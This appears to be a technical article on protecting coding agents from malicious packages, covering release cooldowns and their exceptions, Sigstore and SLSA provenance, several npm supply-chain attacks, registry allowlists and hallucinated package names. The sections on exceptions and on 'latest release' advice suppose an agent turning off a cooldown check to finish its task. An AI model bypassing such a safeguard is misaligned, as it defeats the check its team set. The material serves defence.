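npm and PyPI use Sigstore, a public signing system, for provenance attestations. Sigstore's log, called Rekor, is a public record of signatures that anyone can search. In the original version of the log, the recorded time shows when Rekor added the entry. A timestamp authority is a separate service that receives the hash of a signature and returns a signed statement of the current time. Either record proves that the signature existed by then.

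Sigstore needs this proof because its signing certificates expire after about ten minutes. Someone checking a signature a year later has to know that the signer made it while the certificate was still valid.

The time in a signature's log entry doesn't show when somebody wrote the code or when the registry made the package public. Suppose a project signs a package on Monday and uploads it on Friday. On Saturday the signature is five days old, but scanners have had the package for only one day. They couldn't scan it from the log entry, which contains a hash rather than the package itself. A cooldown should therefore count from the upload.

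A signature's timestamp can still show that a mirror's upload date is wrong. Build systems normally sign a package just before uploading it, so an upload date days before the signature is probably wrong.

### Popularity

Registries count downloads themselves, but anyone can raise the count by downloading a package repeatedly, and routine downloads by mirrors and automated builds also raise it. The malicious package indexed-btree had millions of downloads, according to The Hacker News. GitHub stars are no more reliable, since an account can star a project without ever using it. The publisher also supplies the repository link, so the stars an agent finds there may belong to someone else's software.

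Even a package that is really popular can be taken over, as the attacks on axios and chalk showed, so a high download count shouldn't exempt a package from any other check. A low count is more useful, as a warning. If an agent recalls a package as the standard library for some task but the registry shows a few dozen downloads a week, the agent has probably got the name wrong.

| Signal | Who can set it | What it may be used for |
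|---|---|---|
| Upload time of a version | The registry, or a mirror that supplies its own dates | Counting a cooldown |
| Creation date of a package | The registry or mirror | Spotting newly registered names |
| Last push of a Docker Hub tag | Docker Hub, when the publisher pushes | Counting a cooldown for the tag's current content |
| Publication date of a GitHub release | GitHub, when the maintainer publishes | Dating the release, if its tag can't move |
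| Commit date | Whoever makes the commit | Investigating an incident, but not counting a cooldown |
| Tag or version number | The publisher, or anyone with stolen access | Choosing a version, but not judging its age or safety |
| File hash or full commit identifier | Nobody directly; it follows from the content | Confirming that the content hasn't changed |
| Time in a signature log or from a timestamp authority | The log or the authority | Proving that a signature existed by then; checking a mirror's dates |
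| README, author field and repository link | The publisher | Finding documentation, but not approving a package |
| Download count | The registry, but anyone can inflate it | Questioning an unexpectedly obscure package |
| GitHub stars | Any GitHub account | Background information only |

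## Letting urgent fixes and other exceptions through

A cooldown delays every new release, including those that fix security flaws, according to RubyGems' *How to delay new gem versions with cooldown*. Once a flaw is public, a project that waits seven days for the fix gives attackers seven more days to exploit it. Most tools therefore offer a way to skip the wait. These exceptions differ in who can grant them and how long they last, and a careless one can exempt a package from the wait for years.

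### The cost of old versions

According to Sharma and colleagues, a 2015 study by Cox and colleagues found that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues as up-to-date systems. This is a correlation, and teams that neglect updates may also neglect other security work. The finding also doesn't show how much risk a one-week delay adds.

Most projects are much further behind than that. Sharma and colleagues also cite Datadog's 2026 finding that the median dependency in production services is 278 days behind its latest major version. A seven-day wait would add about 2.5% to that delay. A cooldown is a bigger drawback for a team that normally installs security fixes within hours.

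Pinning, which means requiring one exact version in the manifest, keeps a project on old versions for longer than a waiting period does, because the version changes only when somebody edits it. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) used npm's resolver to simulate how the dependencies of many npm packages and GitHub projects would have changed over 12 months. Pinning direct dependencies left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. In projects with at least 498 direct and transitive dependencies, it even increased exposure to malicious updates, because of how npm resolves versions. About a quarter of the GitHub projects in the sample were that large.

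A cooldown doesn't have this problem, since each release becomes available once it is old enough. But a developer who pins a package to get an urgent fix early creates a small version of the problem, because somebody has to remember to remove the pin.

He and colleagues also note that many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, whereas malicious code can do harm immediately. So delaying an average bug fix by a week is probably less dangerous than installing every release on its first day. Exceptions matter for the few flaws that attackers are already exploiting or could easily exploit.

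Urgent fixes may soon become more common. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, found that disclosures of new vulnerabilities in 2026 were running 46.3% above a projection made four months earlier, according to Trinity Cyber's *The Vulnerability Tsunami*. Sharma and colleagues cite *Accelerate Deployment for the Vulnerability Tsunami*, published in August 2026 by the software security expert David A. Wheeler, as arguing that updates must be deployed faster because there are so many new vulnerabilities.

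That is a good argument against a cooldown without exceptions, but a weaker one against a cooldown that lets security fixes through, as long as the tool can recognize them. Tools usually do this by looking for an advisory, which a maintainer may publish several days after the fix or not at all. Such a fix has to wait like any other release, which is a reason not to make the wait longer than necessary. GitHub says it chose three days for Dependabot partly to avoid holding dependencies back longer than needed.

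### Automatic exceptions for known flaws

Dependabot opens pull requests for security updates immediately, according to GitHub. Rust's *cargo_min_publish_age* (2026), the accepted design for Cargo's own waiting period, notes that Renovate's security updates also skip the wait.

A package manager with its own cooldown could still prevent the bot from preparing the fix. Dependabot avoids this for pnpm and Yarn by setting their wait to zero while it creates a security update. The project's automated build may then reject the update, because recent versions of pnpm check the age of every package version in the lockfile. Someone then has to exempt the fixed version in the project's settings before the build will pass.

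The exception also covers only the bot's own updates. If an agent finds the same vulnerability and runs `npm install` to fix it, npm's cooldown still applies.

Hex, the package manager for the programming language Elixir, builds the exception into its resolver, so it works for anyone at the command line. Meadows-Jönsson (2026), in *Hex v2.5 released*, calls it a "deliberate escape hatch" for projects locked to a version that has an advisory or that its maintainers have retired. Hex's current documentation, *Dependency security*, mentions only advisories. The exception it describes also covers the locked version's direct dependencies, because the fix may need newer releases of those too.

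When a project uses a package version with an advisory, Hex lets any newer version of that package skip the wait, not just the release that contains the fix. The exception lasts until the project moves to a version without an advisory, so a project that puts off the upgrade for months has no cooldown on that package during that time.

Organizations using Hex can also publish a signed policy that sets a cooldown for all their projects, and an advisory doesn't lift this cooldown. An administrator has to add an override, which can apply to a single version and include an explanatory comment. Hex records the change in the organization's audit log. The override needs Hex 2.6 or later; version 2.5 silently ignores it and keeps blocking the release. This process leaves the best record of any exception compared here, but an urgent fix may have to wait until an administrator is available.

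### Exceptions that somebody has to request

Cargo's design has no automatic exception for security fixes. A developer who needs a new release early runs `cargo update` with `--precise` and the exact version number, and sets an environment variable that turns off the age check for that command. In Rust's example, this updates clap, a library for command-line programs, from version 4.3.0 to the two-day-old 4.5.3, and also updates two related packages.

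Cargo writes the chosen versions to `Cargo.lock` and keeps using them. The age check applies again to the next command, so clap's next release has to wait as usual. But turning off the check also turns it off for transitive dependencies, so Cargo may install new versions that the fix doesn't need.

Cargo's designers considered a mode that would accept a new version only when no older one fits. They postponed it because an attacker who controlled a package could publish a malicious version and withdraw the safe ones, leaving only the malicious version available. Under the accepted design, Cargo stops with an error when no older version fits. The same risk is a reason to turn on pnpm's strict mode.

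#### Exemption lists

pnpm, npm, Yarn and uv let a project exempt packages by name. codenote's *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* describes a project that needed an urgent fix for React, a library for building web interfaces, while pnpm was enforcing a 24-hour wait. The developer added `react`, `react-dom` and their two packages of type definitions to the exemption list and could install the fix immediately. The wait stayed in place for everything else.

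The four entries name packages but no versions, so every later React release will also skip the wait until somebody deletes the entries. Cargo's cooldown omits an exemption list for this reason. The Rust project describes such lists as "a static solution (all versions) for a transient problem". pnpm also accepts entries for one exact version, which avoid the problem because they have no effect once that version is old enough to pass the wait.

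Exemptions can also grow too broad when people use them to stop builds from failing. Classmethod recommends exempting frequently updated packages as a short-term workaround for the failures that caniuse-lite caused. A project with this exemption would keep installing versions that hardly anyone has examined. pnpm also accepts patterns, and Kochan gives the example `@eslint/*`, which exempts every package published under the name of the code checker ESLint. An attacker who stole a single token for that group could then get past the wait.

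The code editor VS Code exempts extensions published by Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI from its two-hour delay. But well-known publishers can also lose control of their packages, as Microsoft did when malicious releases of its durabletask package appeared on PyPI.

Tanaka and colleagues found exemption lists in only 5 of 251 Dependabot ecosystem settings with a cooldown. Some projects had exempted their own organization's packages, which are less likely to surprise them. Another reason for exemptions was that security-critical libraries, such as cryptographic ones, needed fast fixes. But Dependabot's security updates already skip the cooldown, so exempting a cryptographic library mainly speeds up releases that have no advisory, which can include both unannounced fixes and malicious versions.

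One project exempted an action because it was blocking the automated build. Four of the five exemption lists were added after the project adopted its cooldown, and the researchers saw no project remove a list while keeping the cooldown. Five cases over ten months are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the concern that temporary exemptions become permanent.

#### Exempting a source or a single command

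Bundler lets a project set a different waiting period for each source. In the example from RubyGems' *Cool down before you install* (2026), a project waits seven days for packages from rubygems.org and zero days for packages from its company's private server. This suits internal code, which the company's developers wrote and may need to deploy the same day. But if the private server also passes on public packages, the exemption covers those too. Cargo's design and Hex offer similar settings.

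A package version can also bypass the waiting period unintentionally if the server doesn't provide its upload date. Bundler, for example, accepts any version without a date. The rubygems.org index it reads now includes upload dates, but older servers and some private ones don't provide them.

For an urgent public fix, Bundler's `--cooldown 0` option turns off the wait for one command. RubyGems recommends naming the package to update and adding `--conservative`, which minimizes changes to other packages. Without that option, an update meant to fix one flaw could also install several unrelated releases published that morning.

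| Exception | Who can grant it | What record it leaves | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependabot security update | Nobody has to; whoever merges the pull request accepts it | The pull request | With that update |
| Hex: advisory on the locked version | Nobody has to | The new version in the lockfile | When the locked version has no advisory |
| Hex: override in an organization's policy | An administrator | The signed policy, the audit log and an optional comment | When an administrator removes it |
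| Cargo: one chosen version | Anyone who can run the command | The new version in `Cargo.lock`, without a reason | After the command |
| Exemption list: package name | Anyone who can edit the settings | The settings file and its history | When somebody deletes the entry |
| Exemption list: one exact version | Anyone who can edit the settings | The settings file and its history | When that version is old enough |
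| Bundler: source with no wait | Anyone who can edit the project's `Gemfile` | The `Gemfile` and its history | When somebody changes it |
| Bundler: `--cooldown 0` | Anyone who can run the command | The new version in the lockfile, without a reason | After the command |

In most of these cases, an agent can grant the exception itself. When every suitable version is too new, the error messages from Bundler and Cargo include instructions for turning off the check, and Hex 2.6 does the same when a policy causes the error. These instructions help a developer in an emergency, but an agent trying to finish its task can follow them too.

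For projects where agents install packages, the best of these options is to exempt one exact version in a settings file that agents can't change without a person's approval. The project's history then includes the reason for the exemption, and the exemption doesn't need to be removed later. If the fix depends on new releases of other packages, each of those releases needs its own exemption.

### False advisories

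Letting security fixes skip the wait gives attackers a reason to disguise a malicious release as a fix. If an attacker published a false advisory about a package's current version, tools that make automatic exceptions could offer the malicious release immediately. Woodruff replies that this would shorten the attacker's window and draw attention to the release.

The reply is convincing for popular packages. Security companies and cautious users read new advisories, and a package's real maintainers would know that they hadn't fixed any such flaw. An attacker who wants to stay undetected for a few days would gain little from the publicity of a false advisory. None of the attacks described earlier is known to have involved one.

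Even a malicious release that is available only briefly can be installed if nobody has to approve the update. Dependabot proposed the malicious axios version to one project five minutes after its upload, and a project that merges security updates automatically could install a release falsely labeled as a security fix almost as quickly. It is safer to let the bot open these pull requests immediately but have a person merge them. The reviewer can check whether the maintainers have confirmed the flaw and whether the release changes the affected code.

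A package's release notes are much weaker evidence than an advisory, because the publisher writes them. An agent that finds "critical security fix" in the release notes should report it to a person and leave the cooldown on.

### Advice to use the latest release

Much of the advice for coding agents encourages them to use the newest version. The *Security-Focused Guide for AI Code Assistant Instructions*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025), gives developers sample instructions for their assistants, including one to "prefer the latest stable release". The instructions don't mention a waiting period, and the guide came out in August 2025, a month before pnpm and Yarn introduced theirs.

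Balter and Wheeler (2025) explain in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* that models learned from large amounts of code, much of it insecure, so developers have to ask for security explicitly. Preferring the latest release makes sense because models recall old versions from training, but it becomes a problem when the latest release is an hour old.

Whether the advice conflicts with a cooldown depends on how the agent requests the package. If it runs `npm install axios` without a version, npm selects the newest release that is old enough, which satisfies both rules. If the agent first looks up the newest version number and requests that exact version, the install fails when the release is still too new. The agent has followed its instructions and still gets an error, so it may look for a way around the cooldown.

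YUL, the tool by Sharma and colleagues, turns the advice into a strict rule by blocking versions older than the latest release. If a project also uses a seven-day cooldown and a package's latest release is two days old, no exact version satisfies both rules, because YUL blocks the older versions and the package manager blocks the newest.

YUL accepts any version range that includes the latest release, and the resolver then picks the newest version in that range that has passed the cooldown. YUL also allows install commands that don't specify a version. An agent can therefore avoid most conflicts between YUL and the cooldown by letting the package manager choose the version and record it in the lockfile.

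This solution isn't available for GitHub Actions, since no package manager chooses the version. YUL tells the agent to use the full commit identifier of the latest release, which protects the project if someone later moves a tag but also gives it the new release without any wait. pinact, another tool that pins actions to commits, has an option for a minimum age. A tool like YUL could avoid the conflict by comparing versions with the newest release that the cooldown allows.

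Some package managers already show when a cooldown is holding back an update. In RubyGems' example, `bundle outdated` lists aws-partitions 1.1251.0 as installed and 1.1256.0 as the latest, and notes that the cooldown has three days left. Hex gives the date on which a blocked version becomes available, and Cargo's planned output shows how long ago the newer version came out. An agent that reads this output can see that the project is behind on purpose. A better instruction than "prefer the latest stable release" would be to use the newest release the project's cooldown allows, and to ask a person if a security fix can't wait.

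## Checking signed provenance

A provenance attestation shows which build a release came from, which a cooldown doesn't. A tool can use it to detect a release uploaded from outside the project's usual build. This works even if nobody has examined the release yet, so it can also help with urgent fixes that skip the cooldown. But an attestation identifies only the build, so malicious code can have a valid one, as the first ChainDrop releases did.

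### How a build system makes an attestation

An attestation usually starts with trusted publishing. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and which workflow file may publish a package. Datadog Security Labs describe this setting as a policy for who may publish what, and from where. A release from GitHub to npm then goes through these steps:

1. GitHub starts the release workflow on one of its machines and issues it an identity token. This is a short message, signed by GitHub, that contains the repository, the workflow file, the commit and the event that started the run.
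2. The workflow builds the package file and computes its hash.
3. The signing software creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public. It sends the public key and an identity token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate service. Fulcio checks the token and returns a short-lived certificate that ties the key to this workflow.
4. The software writes a statement containing the file's hash and the details of the build, signs it with the private key and discards that key.
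5. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature.
6. npm compares the workflow's identity with the one the maintainer registered and issues an upload credential. The workflow uploads the package file together with its attestation.

The project has no signing key to store, and the upload credential expires within minutes, as Zorz explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026).

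Trusted publishing controls who can upload a package, while the attestation lets users check afterwards where a file came from. On npm, projects that set up trusted publishing get attestations automatically, according to GitHub (2025), unless the publisher turns them off or the package is built from a private repository. A project can also attest a build and then upload it with an ordinary token. npm requires a package to exist before its owner can configure trusted publishing, so the first version of a new package must be published another way.

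PyPI's attestations follow PEP 740, a standard for publishing them alongside each file. PyPI accepts an attestation only if it matches the trusted publisher that uploaded the file. The signed statement in the usual PyPI attestation contains less than npm's. It records only that a certain identity published the file, and the repository, workflow and commit are in the certificate.

GitHub lists npm, PyPI, RubyGems, NuGet (for .NET) and Crates (for Rust) among the registries that support trusted publishing. However, in August 2026 InfoQ (2026) described trusted publishing on npm as opt-in and "unevenly adopted". There seems to be no current public count of how many npm packages have attestations. A team can run `npm audit signatures` to see how many of the packages installed in its own project have verified attestations.

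### One verification, field by field

TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications, publishes packages from the GitHub repository TanStack/router. Suppose an agent is about to install one of them, and its team has already recorded which repository and workflow to expect. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, published the real builder, repository and workflow values below after an attack on TanStack.

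| Field | Value | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Package and version | The name and version of the attested package | The package the agent requested |
| File hash | A SHA-512 fingerprint | The hash of the file it has just downloaded |
| Certificate | Issued by Fulcio for a GitHub workflow | Sigstore's root certificates, which the verifier already has |
| Log entry | A time and a proof that the log contains the signature | The period in which the certificate was valid |
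| Builder | `github.com/actions/runner/github-hosted` | A machine run by GitHub, not by the publisher |
| Repository | `TanStack/router` | The repository the team recorded |
| Workflow and branch | `release.yml@refs/heads/main` | The workflow and branch of earlier releases |
| Commit | A full commit identifier | The history of the main branch |

Anyone can check the hash, the certificate and the log entry without knowing anything about TanStack. If one of these checks fails, the file or its attestation isn't genuine and the install should stop.

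The verifier has to know which repository and workflow to expect. An attacker can build a package in their own repository and get a valid attestation, but it won't contain `TanStack/router`. A tool that checks only whether the attestation is valid would accept the attacker's package.

The expected repository should come from a list that the team maintains or from the attestations of earlier releases that the team already trusts, not from the package itself, because the publisher writes that link. philna.sh (2026), a developer's guide to trusted publishing, says that the repository named in `package.json` should match the one that publishes the package. An attacker can meet this requirement by publishing from their own repository and naming it in `package.json`.

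A reviewer or another agent can compare the source code at the commit recorded in the attestation with the source of the previous release. Without an attestation, they would have to guess which commit produced the package.

### What the SLSA levels mean

SLSA stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Its specification includes a format for attestations, which npm uses, and three levels for the build systems that create them. SignPath's *SLSA in Enterprise Environments* summarizes the levels in similar terms to these:

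| Level | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of how the package was built | Useful information, but easy to fake |
| Build L2 | A hosted build system that creates and signs the record | A link to a repository that someone with only a stolen upload token can't forge |
| Build L3 | A build system that also isolates builds and keeps signing credentials out of their reach | Protection when an attacker gets code into one of the project's other builds |

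npm's built-in provenance reaches L2, according to SLSA. A project on GitHub can get to L3 by handing its build to a shared workflow that it doesn't write itself. The project's own developers then have less power over the build, but users have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

SLSA levels don't measure code quality or show whether the code is malicious. According to the specification, SLSA doesn't address producers who publish malware on purpose, although provenance may force them to put the malicious code in a public repository, where others can find it. A package's level doesn't cover its dependencies, so a verifier has to check every transitive dependency separately.

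### Malicious releases with valid attestations

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attacker did this without stealing an npm token. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from an outsider's pull request with too many permissions. That code planted malicious files in a cache shared with the release workflow, which loaded them when maintainers merged unrelated changes. The malware then took the release workflow's identity token and published the packages.

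The attestations on these packages had the builder, repository and workflow shown in the table, and all three were accurate. The packages came from TanStack's release workflow, which was running the attacker's code at the time. A verifier that compared every field with its expected value would have accepted them.

Several reports described these attestations as SLSA Build L3. SLSA disagrees, because L3 requires the build system to prevent one build from planting files in another build's cache, which would have blocked this attack. A valid signature doesn't show what the build system guarantees, so a user who wants L3 has to find that out separately.

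Both workflow runs that published the malware failed because it broke a test. SLSA suggests an alert for packages published by a failed run, and estimates that such an alert could have cut the exposure by hours. That estimate looks high for detection alone, since InfoQ reports that outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack had no internal alert and acknowledged that a less clumsy attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

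The malware was also a worm that spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reports that the attack reached it the same day. The security company Mandiant later found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

TanStack responded by removing the unsafe workflow pattern, emptying its caches and pinning its GitHub Actions to full commit identifiers. In June, GitHub limited how less trusted workflows can change a shared cache. It also changed its standard action for downloading a repository's code. The action now blocks untrusted code from outside copies of the repository in the workflows attackers most often exploit, unless the project opts out.

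These changes closed the route used against TanStack but didn't stop attackers from publishing through other projects' build systems. On August 28, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of the package on npm, all with valid provenance. TanStack doesn't maintain the package, which generates code for its TanStack Query library. 三村's *TanStack Query向けnpmにサプライチェーン攻撃* (2026) reports that the versions were published through the project's legitimate GitHub Actions. The malware stole credentials and, according to Aikido's *Popular code generator for TanStack Query hit by supply chain worm*, spread to every package the victim maintained.

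A simpler attack on September 9 targeted @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, an MCP server, which is a program that gives AI agents access to extra tools. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports CloudSEK's finding that someone had used the maintainer's GitHub account for 105 minutes. The attacker edited the release workflow to publish without human involvement, and GitHub built and attested the malicious version as usual. It was the latest version for about 36 minutes. The malicious code ran when someone started the server, not when they installed it.

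The attestation still had some value in this case because it contained the attacker's commit, so investigators could go straight to the change that produced the malware. A tool could also have compared the release workflow at that commit with the version used for the previous release and flagged the difference for human review. CloudSEK recommends that maintainers set up alerts for changes to a release workflow's triggers. The attacker made such a change 14 minutes before the workflow could publish unattended.

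Two other measures from SLSA could catch some of these releases. One is to have independent rebuilders build a package again from the same source on their own machines. A rebuild would have exposed the TanStack malware, which came from a poisoned cache rather than the source code, but it would have reproduced the dforge-mcp malware, which was in the source code. The other measure is SLSA's newer source attestations, which record whether a commit went through the required review. A user who insisted on review could have rejected the dforge-mcp release, but TanStack's source attestations would have been in order because its maintainers had merged only legitimate changes.

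### The npm trusted-publishing flaw

In October 2026, Bloom Security reported a flaw in npm's trusted publishing. When a maintainer registered a repository, npm stored its name but not the permanent number that GitHub gives each repository. If the maintainer later renamed, transferred or deleted the repository, another GitHub user might be able to claim the old name and publish new versions of the package. GitHub's identity tokens already contained the permanent number, but npm ignored it until the repository had published its first version, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

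Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. Zorz notes that this averages several hundred per package, so most were obscure. Bloom confirmed the flaw on a package and repositories it controlled. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited it against a real project.

A release published this way would have had a valid attestation identifying the attacker's repository, which now had the maintainer's old repository name. A verifier that compared only names could have accepted it. The attacker's repository would have had a different permanent number, but the original repository had never published a version, so there was no earlier attestation to compare. A team would have needed to record the original repository's number some other way.

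When an owner renames or deletes an account, GitHub blocks reuse of the names of any repositories that had more than 100 clones (full downloads) in the previous week. Bloom left those out of its count. GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) described package managers as an extra layer of defense against reused names, because users download packages from a registry rather than directly from the repository. For the exposed packages, trusted publishing removed that layer. PyPI's version avoids part of the problem by also storing the repository owner's permanent account number.

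Bloom reported the flaw on June 6. GitHub confirmed it three days later and announced a fix on October 2. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the repository publishes a version in that time. The first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. Changing the repository starts a new 48-hour period. npm also no longer accepts identity tokens from workflow runs triggered by issue comments.

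Zorz points out that GitHub's statement leaves open whether configurations that had published before October received the same protection. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, said the flaw lasted only until the first release, which suggests that those configurations were already protected.

### What a missing attestation can show

All of these attackers needed control of a project's build system, or of a repository name the project trusted. Many others have only a stolen upload token, which lets them upload a file under the project's name but not make GitHub confirm that the project's workflow built it. The SLSA specification cites Codecov, where an attacker used leaked credentials to replace one of the company's downloads. Provenance would have shown that the replacement didn't come from the expected build.

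If a package has had attestations for a year and its newest release has none, something has changed. GitHub calls this a valuable signal and says the community uses it to look for attackers with stolen credentials.

The malicious versions in the axios attack had no provenance, according to AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance*. Version 1.14.1 clearly lost the provenance that earlier 1.x releases had. For 0.30.4, the loss may show only in a comparison with the 1.x releases, because earlier 0.x releases may never have had attestations.

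pnpm can refuse such a release. Its setting `trustPolicy: no-downgrade`, introduced in version 10.21, ranks trusted publishing above an attestation made without it, and ranks both above no evidence at all. If any version with an earlier publication date had stronger evidence than the one pnpm is about to install, the install fails. pnpm goes by date and not by version number, so it would have refused axios 0.30.4 as well as 1.14.1, because the project had already published 1.x releases with better evidence.

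The same rule can block legitimate releases. A maintainer may publish a fix for an old release line by hand while the main line uses trusted publishing, and pnpm's check can't distinguish this from an attack. A project can exempt one exact version through `trustPolicyExclude`, or use `trustPolicyIgnoreAfter` to skip the check for versions older than a chosen age. A person should confirm with the maintainers that they made the release before anyone adds an exemption.

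False alarms should become rarer as maintainers have fewer reasons to upload with a token. Until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted-publishing configuration per package, so some maintainers kept a stored token for prereleases or other special cases. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced the removal of that limit. npm also plans to stop direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication, aiming for January 2027.

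Projects that can't switch to trusted publishing by then can use a token that uploads releases only to npm's staging area. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that these tokens can still move labels such as "latest", so maintainers have to protect them like any other token.

A downgrade check can't flag a package that has never had an attestation. It also can't flag a hallucinated package name that an attacker has just registered, because there is no earlier release to compare with.

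### What installers check by default

Agents install too many packages for anyone to compare repositories by hand. Bloom estimates from its customers' data that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting transitive dependencies. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages exposed by the npm flaw. The package was vulnerable to takeover, though not necessarily malicious, and the agent had no way to detect either problem.

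The SLSA specification suggests that registries could reject a package at upload if it didn't come from the expected repository, and that package managers could reject it at download if a trusted system didn't build it. npm and PyPI check the attestations they receive, but accept packages without any. Ordinary installs with npm and pip don't verify attestations. npm 12 didn't change this, although GitHub says it started blocking dependencies from Git or other web addresses by default.

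| Command or setting | What it checks | If the attestation is missing | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npm install` and `npm ci` | The file's hash | Installs the package | Yes |
| `npm audit signatures` | npm's own signatures and any attestations, after the install | Reports no error | No |
| pnpm's `trustPolicy: no-downgrade` | Whether an earlier release had stronger evidence | Refuses if an earlier release had one | No |
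| `pip install` | The file's hash, if the index or project provides one | Installs the package | Yes |
| `pypi-attestations verify` | One file's attestation against a repository the user names | Fails | No |

`npm audit signatures` confirms that the attestations it finds are genuine, but it doesn't check whether they name the repository a team expects. It also can't treat a missing attestation as an error, because so many legitimate packages have none. The malicious axios releases would therefore have passed, and CloudSEK says the dforge-mcp release would have too.

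pnpm's check has a different weakness. It reads npm's record of how each version was published and doesn't verify the signature itself. If a private mirror leaves out that record for every version, no release looks worse than the ones before it, and the check probably does nothing. A team can test this by looking at the mirror's data for a package that is known to use trusted publishing.

pnpm users should turn on the downgrade check alongside the cooldown, because it runs before the install and needs no list of expected repositories. In an npm project, an agent can install with `--ignore-scripts` and run `npm audit signatures` before it builds, tests or imports anything. A separate script would still have to compare each attested repository with the team's list and stop if a package has lost its attestation. Writing that script for every transitive dependency is a lot of work, so it makes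 sense to start with the packages that the project names in its manifest and those that run install scripts.

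## Limiting which packages and registries an agent may use

A package from an unknown publisher can be old enough to pass any cooldown and have a valid attestation from that publisher's own repository. An allowlist still blocks that package because nobody on the team has approved it, but also blocks useful packages until somebody has reviewed them.

### Three kinds of allowlist

The shortest kind of allowlist names only registries. It stops an agent from installing packages from an unlisted server, for example when following instructions on a web page. But if the list includes the public npm registry, the agent can still install any package on it, including malicious ones.

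An allowlist can also name publishers. On npm, teams usually do this by scope, the part of a package name before the slash, such as `@eslint` in `@eslint/js`. Only accounts authorized by the scope's owner can publish under it, so one entry for `@eslint/*` covers all of ESLint's scoped packages, including future ones. An official-sounding scope may not belong to the organization its name suggests, because anyone can register an unclaimed one. Many older npm packages have no scope, and PyPI doesn't use scopes. For those packages, a team can list the source repository that should appear in the package's attestation.

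The strictest allowlists specify individual packages, either by name alone or with exact versions and hashes. A lockfile works this way for a single project if agents install with `npm ci`, which installs only the packages in the lockfile. Similarly, pip's `--require-hashes` mode rejects any file whose hash isn't in the project's requirements file.

Teams can combine these lists. Nesbitt gives the example of an agent that needs only its company's private registry and a handful of vetted public packages. Such an agent shouldn't be able to fetch any other package from npm or PyPI.

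### How a registry proxy applies the list

The private mirrors that many companies already run can also enforce an allowlist. Such a mirror, called a registry proxy, fetches packages from npm or PyPI, keeps copies and passes them on. With an allowlist on the proxy, an install works like this:

1. The agent runs `npm install fastify` in a container where the proxy is the only configured registry. npm asks the proxy which versions of Fastify exist.
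2. The proxy looks for Fastify on the allowlist. If the name isn't there, the proxy returns an error and the install stops.
3. If the name is there, the proxy gets the version list from the public registry, removes any versions the team doesn't allow and returns the rest.
4. npm's resolver picks a version and asks the proxy about Fastify's dependencies, then about their dependencies. The proxy checks each of these names as well.
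5. npm downloads the chosen files from the proxy and checks their hashes.

The proxy receives the name of every package npm requests, including dependencies, whereas a tool that reads only the agent's command would find one name. The proxy misses dependencies that are copied inside another package's file, because npm doesn't request those separately.

The team also has to keep the agent from reaching public registries directly, because npm lets anyone choose a different registry for a single command. If a firewall blocks those connections, the team doesn't have to rely on the agent to notice that a registry is untrusted. An administrator has to delete malicious releases from the proxy's cache, because removing a release from npm doesn't delete the cached copy.

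### Names that models invent

Slopsquatting is registering a hallucinated package name in the hope that someone will install it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word to Seth Larson, whose workaround for pip's fixed dates was mentioned earlier.

In the best-known measurement of these names, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that they found that, on average, 5.2% of the packages commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names, and 81% of these names each appeared in only one model's output.

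Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned didn't exist. The open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was now no worse than the commercial ones. The lowest rate was about the same as that of the best 2024 model. All five models have newer successors, which may do better.

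The five models also had 104 invented package names in common. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once, although the registries block some of the names. More than half of these names differed from a real package's name by a single character.

Attackers have made little use of this so far. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov followed, people registered 25 within about six months. One of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may be harmless reservations. The list of 104 was accidentally public for those six months, with no measurable effect on registrations. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

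These rates describe models that answer without tools. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can look for the right name. But once an attacker has registered the made-up name, the install succeeds and the agent gets no error. Nesbitt suggests logging failed installs because they show which names attackers might want to register.

#### Defenses inside the model

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways to make models invent fewer package names without retraining them. Five changed how the model picks each word. In the sixth, Self-Refine, the model criticized and revised its own answer up to five times. The seventh, retrieval, searched the registry for five related packages and added them to the prompt.

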